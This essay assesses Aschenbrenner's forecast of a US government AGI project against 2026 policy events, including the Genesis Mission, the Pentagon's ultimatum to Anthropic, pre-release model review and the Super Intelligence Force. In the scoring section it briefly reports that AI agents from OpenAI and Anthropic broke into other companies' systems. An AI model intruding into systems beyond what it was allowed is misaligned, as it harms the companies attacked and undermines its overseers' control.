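In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for an AGI programme, but Congress does not appear to have acted on the request. The AI bills that members worked on in 2026 had other purposes. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a broad AI bill that opens with rules for frontier AI (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). By November Trahan was reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her new version would expand safety incident reporting and require audits when a company's AI systems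 help to build new models with little human involvement.

The annual defence bill would have been a natural place for multiyear AI contracts, but in late 2026 lawmakers were instead trying to use it to limit chip sales to China. The leaders of both parties in the House supported the limits, which would slow China but not fund AGI development.

The government also doesn't seem to have given AI hardware a DX rating. Such a rating would be hard to keep secret, because suppliers would have to tell universities and smaller companies why their chips were late.

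The commission moved on to other subjects. According to Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language service (2026), its 2025 report contained 28 recommendations and gave special attention to manufacturing, energy and space. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the AGI programme, talked about the report with a fellow commissioner on the ChinaTalk podcast *The China Commission's Report*. They mainly discussed a new agency for economic statecraft, supplies of rare earths and medicines, quantum software and synthetic biology.

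In November 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its next report, the *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, with 30 recommendations. One chapter covers how China uses data, and another covers China's efforts to control AI technology from chips to finished models. Radio Free Asia's summary covers proposals on both subjects and mentions no AGI programme. The commission wanted independent security tests before anyone used Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, for critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

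The proposal in the new report most similar to the DX rating concerns chip exports. A company selling advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale did not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needed, including for fast memory and advanced packaging. This would put American buyers as a group ahead of Chinese ones, rather than favouring the government's own orders. It could help the private labs a little at almost no public cost.

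By August 2026 Kuiken had a different priority. He told Reuters that the commission's most important recommendation was a national data strategy, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026). Qazinform's *How China's data strategy could reshape the AI race* gives the reasoning: AI companies can collect text from the open internet but not factory and robot records, and China has a very large manufacturing sector. Kuiken was presenting a short paper about data, so he may still have supported an AGI programme. But if the commission had thought the country needed a crash programme, it would probably have kept asking for one until Congress responded.

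Kuiken said on the podcast that members of Congress deal with the "alligators closest to the boat", while the commission looks further ahead and draws attention to what is coming. By that modest standard, the 2024 recommendation did well, since people were still arguing about it two years later.

The 2026 report also gives less support for a crash programme than the 2024 report claimed to. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* reports the commission's finding that China still has far less computing power than the United States, mainly because of American export controls. China's armed forces are trying hard to get Nvidia's best chips, which is a stronger reason to enforce the controls than to spend more than a hundred billion dollars a year on a race.

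Two days later, a House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report on Chinese AI models in the American economy did call for something new to be built. Its first set of recommendations was headed "Build the American Alternative". The report found that American businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the United States had no competitive open-weight model at the price they wanted. The committee chairmen compared this to the spread of cheap Huawei equipment through American phone networks. The alternative would be an inexpensive model that anyone can download, which is almost the opposite of a secret project to build the most capable model.

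### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission and calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order, quoted in Banyan Hill's *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*, adds that the wartime project was a critical basis for the Department of Energy and its national laboratories. The department therefore has a real claim to the Manhattan name, as its laboratories include Los Alamos and Oak Ridge.

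The mission has a different purpose, which is to use AI to speed up scientific research. CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site relaying the news agency UPI, reports that the department is working with private companies, universities, 17 national laboratories and the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. They will build a shared scientific platform and apply it to problems in semiconductors, critical minerals, biotechnology, nuclear energy and other fields.

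A laboratory might use a model to predict which of 10,000 possible battery materials are worth making, so its chemists have to test only 50. Better models help with this work, but it does not require the government to build a model more general than the ones companies already sell.

According to CoinGeek, the mission has a budget of $1 billion, half of it from Japan, the first foreign partner. This figure is uncertain because it is second-hand and CoinGeek does not give the number of years it covers. If it is right, the whole budget would equal about twelve hours of spending by the four main hyperscalers, which are investing about $2 billion a day in 2026. It would be 0.003 percent of US GDP, compared with 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project.

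The $1 billion may leave out supercomputers and staff that the laboratories already had, so the true effort may be larger. But it would have to be more than a hundred times larger to match the wartime share of GDP. Even $10 billion would be only 0.03 percent of GDP.

Japan's part in the Genesis Mission slightly resembles the coalition of democracies that Aschenbrenner predicted. He wanted Japan included because of its place in the chip supply chain. In the mission, Japan contributes money and expertise in quantum technology, fusion and biotechnology, and gains access to American data and technology.

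Some commentators have accepted the administration's comparison. Malmgren (2026), in *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*, applies it to the Genesis Mission. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, published earlier in The New Atlantis, described Stargate, a private data-centre venture involving OpenAI, as a step towards Aschenbrenner's project. It put Stargate's commitments at roughly $100 billion a year, about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project took at its peak. However, private companies control Stargate. The government runs the Genesis Mission, but its funding is less than 1 percent of what that share of GDP would provide.

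### The threat to compel Anthropic

The government came closest to taking control of a frontier lab's product in February 2026. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the military from using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and gave the company until that Friday to accept that term.

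Pentagon officials threatened to cancel the contract, label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, or invoke the Defense Production Act. The third threat was the most relevant to AGI because invoking the act would have forced the company to cooperate. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement, and the dispute was over who could set the limits.

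In an analysis excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein distinguished two demands that the Pentagon might make under the act. It could demand the existing model without the contract's limits on its use, and Rozenshtein thought the law on this was contested. Or it could order Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions, which he considered more extreme.

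President Biden had already applied the act to AI in 2023, but under Title VII, which lets the government collect information. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which authorizes priority ratings. Rozenshtein called this "an enormous escalation". Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act did not cover AI at all, but it did not make every demand lawful.

In the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), Joel Dodge, an attorney at Vanderbilt University, says it would be unprecedented for a government to use the act to make a company produce something the company considers unsafe, or to dictate the company's terms of service.

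Anthropic refused, and the government did not carry out that threat. On the Friday night, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic*, published after that announcement, still describes compulsion under the act as a theoretical option.

The technology journalist Kevin Roose worried at the time that the dispute was an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalisation. The dispute showed that officials were willing to threaten a lab with emergency powers. But the Pentagon wanted a finished product on its own terms and did not ask to direct Anthropic's research. Trump's response also pushed the company further from the government, whereas an administration that saw Anthropic as essential to a national race would have had a strong reason to keep it close.

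### Control over release

In June Trump signed an order under which companies would voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to review a new model before releasing it. An earlier proposal had allowed 90 days. The order also set up a clearinghouse to assess security vulnerabilities in AI models. CoinGeek describes the order as a retreat from the administration's hands-off approach.

By the end of the month the White House had gone beyond voluntary review and was pushing to limit the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*, Combs (2026) reports mounting criticism of the change. In July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use the models.

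This power is significant because a lab that cannot choose its customers has lost control of part of its business to the government, even if its shareholders still own all of it. But this control applies to models the lab has already trained. The White House can delay a release without knowing how to build a model, paying for a data centre or employing any researchers.

A more cooperative arrangement followed on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of several technology companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies promised to work with independent auditors, who would check whether AI systems behaved as their designers intended. They also promised to try to stop their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. The accord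 is voluntary, so it depends on the companies to police themselves.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the words "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed. This could confuse anyone who judges forecasts by matching their terms, because Aschenbrenner meant AI far beyond any human, whereas the order applies the term to existing AI. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* points out that the technology itself did not change.

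The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, sounds most like the predicted project. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its other leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, a lawyer and former financial regulator, told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

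The group's task is to coordinate federal agencies. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the group will not be an AI research laboratory. Clayton has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government's role should be. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the group will examine how companies report hacks and other AI incidents, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers.

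General Groves spent his first 120 days acquiring land and ordering factories. Clayton's group is more like the committee Roosevelt appointed in 1939, which also had to work out what the government should do. That committee eventually led to a bomb project, so the comparison does not rule out a larger programme later.

### Scoring the forecast

The table compares Aschenbrenner's main predictions about the government with events up to the start of December 2026. He gave no separate dates for the last four, which he described as parts of the project.

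| Prediction | Date | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A frightening demonstration of AI | Before the project | Largely happened: AI agents hacked into other companies' systems |
| A sombre mood in Washington | Around 2026 or 2027 | Mixed: Congress is more worried, but the president dismisses the warnings |
| A government AGI project under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not yet |
| The leading labs merge | With the project | No |
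| Congress provides trillions of dollars | With the project | No |
| Core researchers move to a secure site | With the project | No sign of it |
| Democracies form a coalition to build superintelligence | With the project | No, though Japan has joined a science programme |

Aschenbrenner's first prediction was largely right. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The break-ins did not have the effect Aschenbrenner expected on the president, who repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". The administration responded by asking companies for voluntary promises and asking Clayton for a report.

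A second possible trigger also did not lead to a government project. In October, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had identified a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to the head of Nvidia. Nvidia is a chip company, not an AI lab, so the case does not quite match what Aschenbrenner described. Lau and colleagues write that the scandal led to demands for investigations and stricter export controls, but mention no proposal to take over a company.

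The administration's chip policy is probably the best evidence that it did not think it was in a wartime race. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China. If each is about as fast as an H100, that is half the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China, but a government that thought it was in a wartime race would not have approved the sales.

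Government ownership of AI companies also remained an open question. In August, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) discussed public stakes as a possibility, mainly as a way to share the wealth from AI. In November, Ackerman was still calling on the government to seize the companies.

A defender of the forecast can answer that it has two years left and that the government moved in the predicted direction during 2026. At the start of the year, companies released models when they liked. By the autumn, officials were reviewing models and influencing who could use them, and they had put the head of the intelligence agencies in charge of coordinating AI policy. The national security state has become heavily involved, as Aschenbrenner wrote that it would "in one form or another."

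This is a fair defence of the broad claim, but if any involvement counts, the forecast was almost certain to come true, because the military and intelligence agencies were always going to take an interest in such a powerful technology. The more informative claim was that the government would be "at the helm", with the labs merged under it. In December 2026 the companies still decided what to train, employed the researchers and paid for the data centres.

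Government oversight may also make a takeover less likely. If officials can examine a model early, restrict its customers and use it for defence, they already have much of what a state project would give them, at very little cost. A takeover would be worth the disruption only if they wanted something more, such as better protection against spies or a larger training run than any company could manage. But officials who review every new model will learn quickly if one is dangerous, and their contacts at the labs would make it easier to step in.

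The history of the atomic bomb does not settle how long this might take. Roosevelt approved the full project 27 months after he received Einstein's letter. If the commission's 2024 report was equivalent to that letter, the same 27 months end in February 2027. Counting from the creation of the Super Intelligence Force, they end in January 2029, just after Aschenbrenner's window closes. Roosevelt also acted just after Pearl Harbor, and no comparable shock has happened in AI.

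Congress would have to fund the project. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026 and take control in January. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies, chip exports and the White House's ties to the industry. A new bipartisan House caucus wants to limit the dangers of AI while keeping the American lead. Congress could still fund a crash programme in an emergency, as it funded the response to Covid. Without an emergency, a Democratic Congress seems unlikely to give the president trillions of dollars for a joint venture with AI companies while it is investigating both.

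On present evidence, a government project that meets Aschenbrenner's description by the end of 2028 is possible but unlikely. Clayton's report in February could change that if it recommends public funding for frontier training runs or an agreement under the Defense Production Act for the labs to pool their chips. A recommendation for more audits and incident reports would extend 2026 policy and leave the labs in charge of building AGI.
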